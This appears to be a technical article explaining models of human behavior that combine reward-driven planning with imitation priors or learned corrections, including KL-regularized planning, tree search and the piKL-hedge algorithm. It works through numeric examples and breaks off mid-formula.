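# Models of human behavior that combine reward-driven planning with learned behavioral priors or corrections

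## Reward-based planners, imitation policies and the gap in prediction

A model of human behavior assigns a probability to each thing a person might do next. Transport planners use such models to forecast traffic, roboticists to steer machines around people, and psychologists to test theories of choice. One approach is to assume that people act to get what they want. The modeler posits a reward function, which scores each outcome or action by how much the person wants it, and computes which actions maximize the reward. Another approach is to train a statistical model, usually a neural network, to reproduce recorded choices without representing what people want. With plenty of data, the network often predicts better, but the reward function describes what the person wants and can be used to predict choices in places where nobody has recorded any. Hybrid models combine a reward function with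 a model learned from recorded choices.

### A walk through a small grid

In a simple example, a woman walks to work each morning across a neighborhood two blocks wide and two blocks deep. Her home is at the southwest corner and her office is at the northeast corner. She walks only north or east, so there are six possible routes, each four blocks long. The nine street corners are the states, and the actions at each corner are the moves she can make from there. Every block has a reward of −1, for the minute it takes to walk, except the first block north of home, which runs along a noisy road and has a reward of −2.

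The value of an action, written Q, is the reward of the move itself plus the reward still to come. Going east from home costs 1 now and 3 later, so its Q is −4, while the Q of going north is −5. A planner is the procedure that works out these numbers from the reward function and the map, usually backwards from the destination. If she always took the action with the highest Q, she would go east every morning. People are less regular than that, so most models turn Q into probabilities with the softmax rule:

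P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b) / T)

Here P(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, the sum runs over every action b available in that state, and T is the temperature, which sets how random the choices are. The walker goes east with probability 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.73 at 1, and 0.62 at 2. A rule that gives a probability for each action in each state is called a policy.

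Planners differ in how they calculate the reward still to come. Some count only the best continuation. Others use a softened sum over all continuations, so that a corner with more good routes ahead of it is worth more. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this difference matters, and the grid reproduces their point if the noisy road is removed so that all six routes have the same reward. Under the best-continuation rule, a walker who has gone one block north splits evenly between north, which leaves one route, and east, which leaves two. The route north, north, east, east then gets a probability of 1/4 and each zigzag route gets 1/8. The softened sum gives every route 1/6. According to Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity models, the softened version is also the recursion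 behind the standard link-by-link models of transport economics, which developed largely apart from machine learning.

### Fitting the reward, or fitting the choices

Nobody can observe a reward function directly. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem of inferring one from observed behavior, assuming the behavior was optimal. Later methods drop that assumption and search for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable under a softmax planner.

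In the version of Ziebart and colleagues, the fit has a simple reading. The modeler describes each stretch of road by features, such as its type or speed limit, and gives each feature a weight in the reward. The fitting procedure then compares how often each feature turns up in the recorded routes with how often the model expects it, and adjusts the weights until the two agree. Say the walker took the noisy block on 20 mornings out of 100. With a reward of −2 for that block, the model expects about 27. The fit therefore lowers the reward until the expectation falls to 20, which happens at about −2.39 if the temperature stays at 1. (The answer is never unique: as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, infinitely many rewards could explain the same behavior.)

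An imitation policy predicts actions from recorded choices without using a reward. At the walker's first corner, counting is enough. The walker went east on 80 of 100 mornings, so the policy gives east a probability of 0.80. Real problems have too many situations for counting, so a neural network interpolates between them. Zhao and Liang (2022) built such a policy in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, using a method called behavior cloning. They split each recorded taxi trip into separate pairs of situation and turn, then trained a network to give the recorded turn a high probability.

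The two models make identical predictions at the first corner, but their predictions differ when something changes. If the office moves one block south, the planner recomputes Q with the same rewards, whereas the counts describe only walks to the old address. If she goes past a bakery on Fridays, an imitation policy with the day of the week among its inputs will learn this, but the planner will miss it unless the reward includes the bakery.

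### Log-likelihood and accuracy

Held-out log-likelihood is the average log probability a model assigns to a person's actual choices, computed on choices left out of its training. A model that gave every actual choice probability 1 would score zero, and one that gave each of two options probability 0.5 would score −0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Models normally can't reach zero because the choices themselves are partly random.

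The likelihood gap is the difference in this score between a reward-based model and the best direct model of the same choices. If the planner scores −0.80 and the network −0.50, the gap is 0.30 nats per choice. Since exp(0.30) is about 1.35, the network gives the human choice about 1.35 times the probability that the planner does, averaged geometrically. The ratio for a single choice may be 5 or well below 1. Over a trip of ten choices, the ratios multiply to about 20.

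Top-1 accuracy, the share of choices in which the model's most probable action was the one the person took, is a cruder measure. Suppose one model of the walker's first corner gives east a probability of 0.80 and another gives it 0.95. If she goes east on 80 of the next 100 mornings, both have an accuracy of 80%. Their average log-likelihoods per morning are −0.50 and −0.64, because the overconfident model loses 3 nats on each of the 20 mornings when she goes north. Ziebart and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the best-continuation rule with the softened sum on withheld taxi routes in Pittsburgh. Switching to the softened sum raised the overlap between the predicted and actual routes only from 77.3% to 78.8% of the distance, but it raised the log probability per route from −7.91 to −6.85, which nearly triples the probability of a typical route.

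### When each kind predicts better

Reward-based planners sometimes predict better than direct models. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) predicted 55,725 turns at intersections by the same drivers, given the destination. The best models based on counting past turns reached an accuracy of 86.2% and a log-likelihood of −0.319. The reward-based planner reached 91.0% and −0.240, and 93.2% and −0.201 once it also had the time of day and traffic reports. The counting models did worse because they had too few examples. Specifying the destination more finely, which should help, lowered the counting model's accuracy from 85.8% to 59.3% because hardly any past trips matched. The planner needs only a few weights on road features, and these apply equally to streets that no driver in the data has used.

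A table of counts is a weak baseline, though. Zhao and Liang tested a neural imitation policy on 24,470 taxi trips in Shanghai, and it predicted routes better than the established route-choice models they tested, including one that combined a planner with a simple linear reward. On destinations absent from the training data, the imitation policy did much worse than the other models when trained on 100 or 1,000 trips. With 10,000 trips, it roughly matched the best model in the study, which learned a neural reward that varied with the destination. That model predicted best throughout, so a sufficiently flexible reward can close the gap. But its predictions came from a policy network trained alongside the reward, so it is hard to say how much of its advantage came from the reward itself.

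*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019), tests how wrong a planning model's assumptions about a person can be before a neural network does better. The tests were run in simulation, where the researchers could control how the human actually behaved. A robot car starts behind a human-driven car and does best by nudging the other driver aside and passing. The simulated human plans five steps ahead, with a reward for making progress, keeping clear of other cars, staying in lane and on the road, and driving smoothly. One robot was given this structure and learned only the weights, by inverse reinforcement learning. Another predicted the human with a neural network. The researchers scored each robot by the reward it earned in 25 test scenes, so the experiment measures how useful the predictions were, and only indirectly how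 probable they made the human's choices.

When the assumptions were exactly right, the reward-based robot did best and needed the least data. The network did nearly as well, but only with about a hundred times as much data, and only when the researchers kept collecting new interactions as the robot learned. A network trained once on recorded demonstrations never learned to pass.

The researchers then changed the simulated human in seven ways that violated the planner's assumptions. In four of them the reward-based robot kept its lead. A driver with a blind spot, for example, broke the assumption of all-round vision, but the robot was almost never in the blind spot. In the other three, the wrong assumption hurt the robot's performance. When the human was more comfortable with a car behind than with one alongside, the network moved ahead after about 900 samples. When the human planned only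 one step ahead, the network needed about 500. The reward-based robot had settled into its final behavior at around 250 samples, and more data did not improve it because no setting of its weights could represent such a short-sighted driver. With a driver who panicked and stopped whenever a car came close, the network was far better.

These are simulated drivers in one traffic scene, so the sample counts mean little elsewhere. The results fit the pattern expected from statistics, in which strong assumptions help a model when data are scarce, even if the assumptions are somewhat wrong, and limit it when data are plentiful. Choudhury and colleagues also took the models trained on the original human and tested them on the altered ones without retraining. The reward-based model did better every time, even with drivers for whom a retrained network would have beaten it easily.

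That last result is the main argument for keeping a reward in the model. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, quotes Ng and Russell's claim that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task." A transport agency planning a toll needs to forecast behavior that no data set contains yet, and it may also want to know what an hour of driving time is worth to people. According to Tran and colleagues, behavior cloning cannot estimate that value at all. They also caution that a reward carries over to new settings only if it has captured a stable preference, and not the congestion or sensor quirks of the city the data came from.

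### What a planner's misfit can consist of

When a planner predicts worse than an imitation policy, the difference can come from several places.

- The reward may be wrong. It may omit something the person cares about, like the bakery, or give it the wrong shape, as with the driver who minded cars alongside more than cars behind.
- The account of how people plan may be wrong. The short-sighted driver wanted just what the model supposed, but looked one step ahead instead of five.
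- People act from habit. The walker may go on avoiding the noisy road for months after the roadworks have finished, without weighing the routes again. A planner that sees only her current corner has no place for this.
- People misperceive. A driver may not see the car in the blind spot, and a walker may believe that a street is closed when it is open.
- People differ. Ziebart's group asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, and no route got more than eight votes under any conditions. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a separate reward for each highway driver predicted trajectories more accurately than one reward shared by all.
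- Some of the variation is chance, and no model will predict it.

Different causes of behavior can look alike in the data. Tran and colleagues give the example of a driver who goes around a toll road. The detour could reflect sensitivity to price, but it could equally come from a school deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, poor information, congestion or a gap in the GPS record. An unrestricted reward function can represent the effect of any of these six as a preference. The result is a reward error, a systematic difference between the fitted reward and what the person wants. A model with such an error may fit current traffic well but wrongly predict how drivers will respond to a higher toll.

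Hybrid models keep the reward simpler and use a learned component to account for behavior the reward does not explain. In some, an imitation policy serves as a behavioral prior, and the planner is penalized for departing from it. Others add a learned correction to the planner's scores. Choudhury and colleagues ended their paper hoping for a similar approach, one that relies on assumptions when data are scarce and becomes more flexible when there are enough.

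Either design can raise held-out log-likelihood, but the increase alone is not enough to determine whether the learned part captures habit, misperception and similar factors or compensates for a systematic error in the reward. Nor is it enough to determine how much each part contributes to the improvement.

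## Measuring how much of the gap a better model could close

Part of any model's error is due to chance, and no addition to a planner can remove it. A modeler therefore needs to estimate the best achievable score before changing anything. In the earlier example, the walker went east on 80 mornings out of 100 and north on 20. If nothing distinguishes those 20 mornings from the rest, the best any model can do is give east a probability of 0.80 every day, for a log-likelihood of −0.500 nats per morning. The planner with a temperature of 1 gives east 0.73 and scores −0.513. The best model would give north only 0.20, so the planner's 0.27 is not evidence that it was badly wrong on the mornings when she went north.

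The difference of 0.013 nats is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the model's probabilities q lie from the true probabilities p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

A model's expected loss, measured as negative log-likelihood, equals the expected loss of the true probabilities plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it is the only part of the loss that a better model can reduce.

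How much counts as chance depends on the model's inputs. Suppose the walker went north on 20 of 100 working mornings, and those 20 were exactly the Fridays. A model given the day of the week could then score close to zero nats, so the 0.500 nats that looked like chance would be predictable.

### Estimating the ceiling

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, call the error of the best possible rule with a given set of inputs the irreducible error. The log-likelihood of that rule is the prediction ceiling. When the data contain many choices for each situation, a modeler can estimate the ceiling by building a lookup table of what people usually did in each situation and scoring it on held-out choices. The table fails when situations rarely repeat, as the counting models did with the Pittsburgh taxi drivers once the destinations became too specific.

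A flexible neural network can replace the table because it pools data from similar situations. Its held-out score is a lower bound on the best achievable score, since a better network may exist. Researchers usually check for one by enlarging the network until the held-out log-likelihood stops rising.

A plateau in loss as models get larger can reflect limits on training rather than a ceiling on prediction. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 language models on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The eight models they compared most closely had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and their losses on new participants fell between 0.509 and 0.537 nats per choice. Oh and Gobet had also limited how many weights the training could change. When they relaxed this limit, the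 smallest of the eight reached 0.513, slightly better than the 0.516 the largest scored under a tighter limit. In a separate test of the amount of data, four successive doublings reduced the largest model's loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. A plateau is good evidence of a ceiling when a bigger network, more trainable weights and more data all bring little improvement, though Oh and Gobet acknowledge that even then the limit may lie in the training method.

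The data should also be split by person. A network trained on some of a person's choices may use her habits to predict the others, which would raise the apparent ceiling above what a model of people in general could reach. The Psych-101 test set consists of participants who are not in the training set.

The network and the planner should have the same inputs. If only the network has the day of the week, part of the gap between them comes from the bakery, and changing the planner's search or existing reward terms won't close that part. It also helps to test which inputs the network relies on. Oh and Gobet did this for networks trained on Psych-101 by removing parts of the text in 27 experiments and measuring how much of the improvement over random guessing remained. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of it. When Oh and Gobet replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received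 with generic placeholders, the models did worse than guessing. Their predictions therefore depend heavily on the information participants had, although critics had suggested that the models mostly extend patterns in a person's earlier choices.

Such a ceiling holds only for the kinds of task the network was trained on. On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, the losses of the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models were clearly better.

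### Using the network to find predictable errors

A network can also show where a planner's predictions are wrong. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, proposed comparing an interpretable model's predictions with a network's instead of with the raw data. They called this scientific regret minimization because it penalizes a model only for errors it could have avoided.

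Their argument starts from squared errors. Let f(x) be people's true tendency in situation x, and let the observed response be y = f(x) + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ². Let g be the interpretable model and f̂ the network. Then:

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

Both comparisons measure the quantity of interest, E[(f − g)²], plus some error. Comparing with the raw data adds σ², however large the data set is, while comparing with the network adds terms that come from the network's own errors and shrink as the data set grows. Once the last two terms add up to less than σ², the network gives the more accurate estimate. Because f is unknown, the researchers could not check this condition directly, so they treated the data set as large enough once the network predicted better than the interpretable model.

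They tried the method on 15.2 million responses from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide which of two groups of pedestrians a driverless car should hit. Their interpretable model gave each type of character a value, subtracted penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and turned the totals into probabilities with the softmax rule. Its prediction was furthest from the raw data in a dilemma where 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to hit four people and spare a dog and three cats. The model predicted 11.5%, and the network predicted 16.8%. In 44 closely similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents made that choice, so the odd result was very probably an artifact, and changing the model to fit it would have made the model worse.

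The largest disagreements with the network were more useful. Many involved a choice between people crossing illegally and animals crossing legally. The model's penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the value of a human life, but most respondents saved the human. The researchers added a rule favoring humans over animals, along with similar rules for age, sex and other contrasts. After four rounds of revisions, the model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

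### Repairing a planner for 4-in-a-row

In the Moral Machine, each choice is a separate decision. Planning several moves ahead is harder to model. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026), a review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, uses the game 4-in-a-row as one of its main examples. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma had applied the network comparison to this game in 2023.

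Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The data came from a mobile app on which 1.2 million users played 10.9 million games against a computer opponent, making 82.8 million moves. The researchers used 90% of the games for training, 5% for tuning the networks and 5% for testing. They divided the data by game, which is a weaker test than dividing it by person, although the networks received only the board as input, not the player's identity.

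Their planner searches a tree of possible moves. It scores each position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and adding up their weights. It repeatedly extends the line of play that looks best for both sides and discards moves that score poorly. To imitate human lapses, it adds random noise to the scores and ignores some patterns at random on each move. The reward is winning, so the fitted parameters describe how people judge unfinished positions and how they search. Earlier work had tested this planner extensively against alternatives.

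The networks received the same board and gave a probability for each open square. The researchers trained 25 of them, with 5 to 80 hidden layers and 200 to 4,000 units per layer, and stopped when further growth brought almost no improvement. The largest network had a test loss of 1.87 nats per move and predicted 41.71% of moves correctly, compared with 2.17 nats and 34.88% for the planner, a likelihood gap of 0.30 nats per move. The network also reproduced broader patterns of play almost exactly, including how far from the center people placed their pieces and how often they blocked a threat.

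The planner's top move differed from the player's in about 2.7 million test positions. Most positions after the opening occurred only once, so a single move could not show whether the planner was wrong or the player had done something unusual. Many of the planner's worst misses were on moves where the player blundered, such as by failing to take an immediate win, and the network did not predict those moves either. The researchers therefore calculated the KL divergence between the network's probabilities and the planner's in each position, looked through the positions where it was largest, and grouped those that seemed to have the same cause. This led to three repairs, each added to the ones before it.

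- **Opening bias.** People often start in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. Extra weights for the corners produced a small but statistically reliable improvement.
- **Defensive weighting.** The planner often ignored an opponent's threat to win on the next move. Blocking moves scored so low that it discarded them before searching far enough to see the loss. A new weight for immediate threats kept those moves in the search. With this repair and the opening bias, the loss was 0.031 nats lower than the original planner's.
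- **Phantom features.** People sometimes build or block lines that no longer have room for four pieces. Adding these patterns corrected the positions that had suggested the idea but made other predictions worse. On the test set, the result was slightly but reliably worse than with the first two repairs alone, and the researchers concluded that they had no evidence that people use such patterns.

The best version recovered 0.031 of the 0.300 nats, about a tenth of the gap. One likely reason is that the researchers began by repairing the positions where the disagreement was most extreme. The gap is an average over all moves, so modest disagreements in common positions can add up to more than large ones in rare positions. The researchers also left known patterns unrepaired. For example, when a game begins away from the center, people tend to keep playing near the existing pieces, while the planner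 returns to the middle. The planner also used one set of parameters for more than a million users. Players who judge positions differently may not, as a group, behave like any single player, and a network can represent that mixture more easily.

### Completeness

A gap of 0.30 nats does not show whether a planner captures most of what is predictable or very little of it. Fudenberg and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call completeness:

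completeness = (error of naive baseline − error of model) / (error of naive baseline − error at ceiling)

A model's completeness is 0 if it predicts no better than the baseline and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. In one example, 179 students stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The naive baseline, the lottery's average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. A lookup table, which sets the ceiling, had an error of 65.58. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, had an error of 67.38, so it is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95%, complete. Much better predictions for these lotteries would require new inputs, such as information about the individual students.

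The 4-in-a-row losses of 2.17 and 1.87 are two of the three numbers in the formula. The third is the loss of a baseline that the modeler chooses. Picking an open square at random has a loss of 3.58 nats on the first move, when all 36 squares are open, and less as the board fills. With seven or eight user moves in a typical game, the average might be about 3.3, which would make the original planner 79% complete. A rule that favored central squares would be a stronger baseline. If its loss were 2.6, the same planner would be 59% complete, and the defensive repair would add four percentage points instead of two. *Theory as data compression* (2026) includes the baseline as an explicit term in its definition of completeness, and any published completeness figure should be reported with its baseline.

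Completeness also depends on which situations are sampled. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of how people reason about their opponents in simple games. The model was 68% complete in games where no action was clearly inferior to another, and 97% complete in games where one action was by far the best reply to an opponent playing at random.

A high completeness score can also reflect a model's flexibility. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which tests how badly a model fits randomly generated behavior. It runs from 0, for a model that can fit anything, to 1, for one that does no better than a baseline. Prospect theory's restrictiveness is only 0.28 on two-outcome lotteries, so its 95% completeness is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Likewise, a large enough learned part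 can bring a hybrid model's completeness close to 100% even when its planner is poor.

### Centaur as a ready-made reference

Most experiments are too small to train a network of their own, but researchers can use Centaur instead. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by training a language model with 70 billion parameters on Psych-101, as described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. On new participants, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, against 0.56 for cognitive models designed for the individual tasks, and it did better in all but one experiment. Part of its lead may come from adapting to individuals, because its input included each person's earlier choices in the session, while the cognitive models used one set of parameters for everyone.

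In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a published comment on Centaur, Pirolli and co-authors object that Centaur models behavior without cognition. That counts against treating it as a theory of the mind, but estimating a ceiling requires only good predictions. Oh and Gobet recommend such models for this purpose.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a model of how people choose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Their starting model, suggested by another language model, picked the product with more approvals and used the most reliable expert to break ties. They scored models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines the total loss with a penalty for each fitted parameter, so lower is better. The starting model scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. They then examined choices that Centaur predicted well and the starting model did not. In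 all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer approvals but the backing of a more reliable expert. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules lowered the score to 71.7.

In a data set with fewer than 100 participants, the repaired model removed nearly all the error that Centaur had exposed. It did not necessarily predict better than Centaur, because the researchers fitted its parameters to the same participants' choices and only the AIC penalty guarded against overfitting.

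*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) automated the repairs for the same task. A language model received the current model's code and the choices that model predicted less well than Centaur did, then rewrote the code. After five rounds, the average AIC was 80.7, and the best model matched the one repaired by hand.

### Repairing the planner or adding a learned part

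One way to improve a planner that is well below its ceiling is to keep repairing it. Each repair is a claim about how people choose, which new experiments can test. For instance, when their model's errors suggested that people give criminals less protection than other humans, Agrawal and colleagues confirmed it in a preregistered experiment. But a person or a language model has to recognize the pattern and express it as a mechanism. That worked well for driverless-car dilemmas and product ratings, where each choice depends on a short list of attributes. In 4-in-a-row, where changing how the planner scores positions also changes which moves it searches, three attempted repairs left nine-tenths of the gap. In chess, according to Kuperwajs and colleagues, there is still no theory of the steps by which people plan, so modelers have less to repair.

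The other way is to let a neural network learn what is missing, as hybrid models do. This can close much more of the gap without anyone identifying its causes, and in one reward-learning task a hybrid reached the ceiling set by its network. But the learned part may be as hard to interpret as the network it was meant to improve on, and it may carry over poorly to new settings. Liang reports that in studies of risky choice, flexible algorithms predicted better than economic models within one setting but worse when moved to another.

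A modeler can combine the two by first correcting the errors that have a recognizable cause. The learned part then has less to explain and is less able to mask a mistake in the reward.

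## Planning with a penalty for departing from an imitation policy

A hybrid model with a behavioral prior τ penalizes the planner for departing from what people usually do. If most pedestrians at the walker's first corner go east, the planner makes north likely only when its extra reward outweighs the penalty.

### A single choice

For a choice among actions with values Q(a), the planner looks for the policy π that maximizes

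Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π ‖ τ)

The first term is the expected value of following π. The second is the KL divergence of π from the prior, multiplied by the penalty weight λ, which is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence.

To find the best policy, define a candidate

π*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ_b τ(b) exp(Q(b)/λ)

Solving this definition for Q(a) and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

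λ ln Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy and its score is λ ln Z. The planner multiplies each action's prior probability by exp(Q/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Using the prior this way is equivalent to adding a correction of λ ln τ(a) to the planner's value for each action.

For three actions with Q = (1, 0, 0) and τ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the policy at λ = 1 is about (0.40, 0.37, 0.22). Its expected value is 0.40 and its divergence from the prior is 0.11 nats, for a score of 0.30. Copying the prior would score 0.20, and always taking the first action would score −0.61 because its divergence is 1.61 nats. At λ = 0.5 the policy shifts to about (0.65, 0.22, 0.13). The second and third actions have the same value, so their probabilities keep the prior's ratio of 5 to 3 in both cases.

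When λ is very large, the policy is nearly the same as the prior. At λ = 10 it is (0.22, 0.49, 0.29). When λ is very small, the planner almost always takes the action with the highest Q. An action with zero prior probability has zero probability at every λ, however high its Q. If the prior is uniform, it cancels out, leaving the ordinary softmax rule with λ as the temperature.

### Sequences of choices

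In a sequence, the value of an action includes what comes later. The score λ ln Z of the single-choice problem becomes the value of being in a state:

V(s) = λ ln Σ_a τ(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that the action leads to. The planner works backwards from the destination, as before. V(s) lies between the average of the Q values under the prior and the highest Q value. It approaches the average as λ grows and the highest value as λ shrinks.

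This recursion penalizes departures at every future step. A modeler could instead penalize only the present choice and compute Q with an ordinary planner, and the predictions can differ. Suppose going east is worth 1 for certain, while going north leads to a second corner, where an alley is worth 2 and the main street is worth 0. The prior gives east and north equal probability at the first corner, but gives the alley a probability of only 0.05 at the second. With λ = 1 and a penalty on the present choice alone, the planner assumes the person will take the alley, so north is worth 2 and she goes north with probability 0.73. With the penalty at both corners, north is worth only ln(0.05e² + 0.95), or 0.28, and its probability falls to 0.33. Penalizing only the present choice describes a person who plans as if her habits will not affect her later choices, whereas the recursion describes one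 who expects that they will.

When each action has only one possible outcome, the recursion also implies that a route's probability is proportional to its probability under the prior times exp(R/λ), where R is the route's total reward. A uniform prior at every corner therefore does not generally reproduce the maximum entropy model of Ziebart's group. On the walker's grid with equal rewards, that model makes all six routes equally likely, while the uniform prior favors the two routes along the edges, as the best-continuation rule did. The two models agree when every corner has the same number of moves and all routes are equally long.

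If outcomes are partly random, V(s′) becomes its average over the possible next states. The route formula then fails, because it would raise the probability of lucky outcomes as well as good choices. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) likewise describes this kind of planning as exact probabilistic inference when outcomes are certain and approximate inference when they are not.

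The method is older than its use with neural networks. Todorov (2009) studied control problems in which a controller can impose any behavior on a system but pays the KL divergence from its "passive dynamics", meaning what the system does when left alone. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) recast the same class of problems as minimizing a single KL divergence. These problems are easy to solve because the substitution z(s) = exp(V(s)/λ) turns the recursion into a linear equation:

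z(s) = Σ_a τ(a | s) exp(r(s, a)/λ) z(s′)

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, proposed planning with a penalty for departing from a default policy as a model of the brain. A person could store one map of where her default policy tends to lead. Whenever her goals changed, she could reuse the map with a single matrix multiplication instead of searching again. In their account, habits are biases toward the default that vary in strength, and a large enough reward can overcome them. The basic model requires each action to lead to one certain next state, and they handle random outcomes only by approximation.

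### Tree search as penalized planning

Chess and Go have too many positions for a full backward calculation. Many programs, including DeepMind's AlphaZero, use Monte Carlo tree search instead. The program runs a fixed number of simulations from the current position. Each one follows a single line of play, at every position taking the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Here n(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from that position, N is the total for all moves, and c is the exploration constant. The second term favors moves with a high prior probability but few visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, a neural network estimates how the game will end, and the program updates the average Q of each move along the path. The final policy gives each move a probability equal to its share of the visits.

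AlphaZero's designers crafted this formula by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the visit shares approximate the solution of a penalized problem:

maximize Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ_N KL(τ ‖ π), with λ_N = c √N / (|A| + N)

|A| is the number of legal moves, and for long searches λ_N is close to c/√N. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short explanation. If one ignores the 1 in the denominator, the second term of the search formula equals (c/√N) τ(a)/π(a), where π(a) is the move's share of visits. Each simulation goes to the move with the highest total, which raises that move's share and lowers its total, so the totals draw together. Setting them all equal to some number α gives

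π(a) = λ τ(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is also the exact solution of the penalized problem.

The KL divergence here runs from the prior to the policy, the opposite of the direction used so far. For the three-action example, the two penalties give these policies:

| λ | Penalty KL(π ‖ τ) | Penalty KL(τ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.37, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.21 |
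| 0.5 | 0.65, 0.22, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.22, 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 |

The two penalties give similar policies until λ is small. KL(τ ‖ π) becomes infinite if the policy drops any action that the prior allows, so bad moves keep some probability. Under KL(π ‖ τ), their probability falls exponentially with the value they lose. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) used both directions and did not find the choice critical. It could matter for held-out log-likelihood, because people blunder. At λ = 0.1, when a person takes the second action, the model's log loss is 9.1 nats under KL(π ‖ τ) and 3.0 under KL(τ ‖ π).

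A modeler can misread the effect of a longer search because λ_N depends on the search's length. Running a hundred times as many simulations should improve the estimates of Q, but it also cuts the penalty weight to about a tenth. To change only how far ahead the modeled person looks, the modeler also has to raise c tenfold.

Visit shares also make poor probabilities because a short search may never visit the move that a person played, which gives that move a probability of zero and the model an infinite loss. Jacob and colleagues therefore ran the search as usual, then computed the policy from the formula with α, using the Q values the search had found. They dropped |A| from the formula for λ_N. With only 49 visits per search and as many as 362 moves in Go, keeping |A| would have made λ up to about eight times smaller.

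Frankston and Howard apply the same solution at every position in the tree, from the last positions back to the first, which makes the search an explicit recursion like the one for V(s). In their small example, going left earns 1, while going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. With a uniform prior, c = 1 and 1,003 simulations, λ is about 0.03, so the prior has little effect on the second choice. The search assigns that choice a value of 1.98 and goes right with probability 0.984. If the second move were assumed to follow the prior, going right would have a value of −0.5 and the search would go left. The search is often more than 40 times faster than the standard method from a single position because the program can evaluate all positions at the same depth together.

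### When players move at the same time

Tree search of this kind assumes that players take turns. In Diplomacy, a board game about the control of Europe, seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so the value of an action depends on what the others are choosing at that moment. For such games, Jacob and colleagues developed piKL-hedge. It builds on hedge, an older algorithm that finds an equilibrium through repeated simulated play. Each player i has a prior τ_i, which the researchers call the anchor policy, and maximizes expected reward minus λ_i KL(π_i ‖ τ_i). The algorithm repeats three steps:

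1. Compute each player's policy from the update rule below.
2. Draw one action for each player from these policies.
3. For every action a player could have taken, work out the reward it would have earned against the others' drawn actions, and add that to the action's running average, Q(a).

In the notation of Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the update at iteration t is

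π^t(a) ∝ exp( (Q^(t−1)(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ_(t−1) + λ) )

where κ is a temperature that falls toward zero as the iterations accumulate. Once κ is negligible, the rule is τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), the solution for a single choice, with Q now averaged over the other players' behavior. With λ = 0 it is plain hedge. The algorithm's output is the average of the policies over all iterations.

A Diplomacy player has far too many possible combinations of orders for a planner to consider them all. The planner instead took up to 30 likely combinations per player from the imitation policy, looked one turn ahead, and scored the results with a value network trained on human games. The imitation policy therefore also determines which actions the planner can consider.

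Jacob and colleagues proved two guarantees. One limits how far the average policy strays from the prior after T iterations:

KL(π̄ ‖ τ) ≤ (1/λ) (R_T/T + D)

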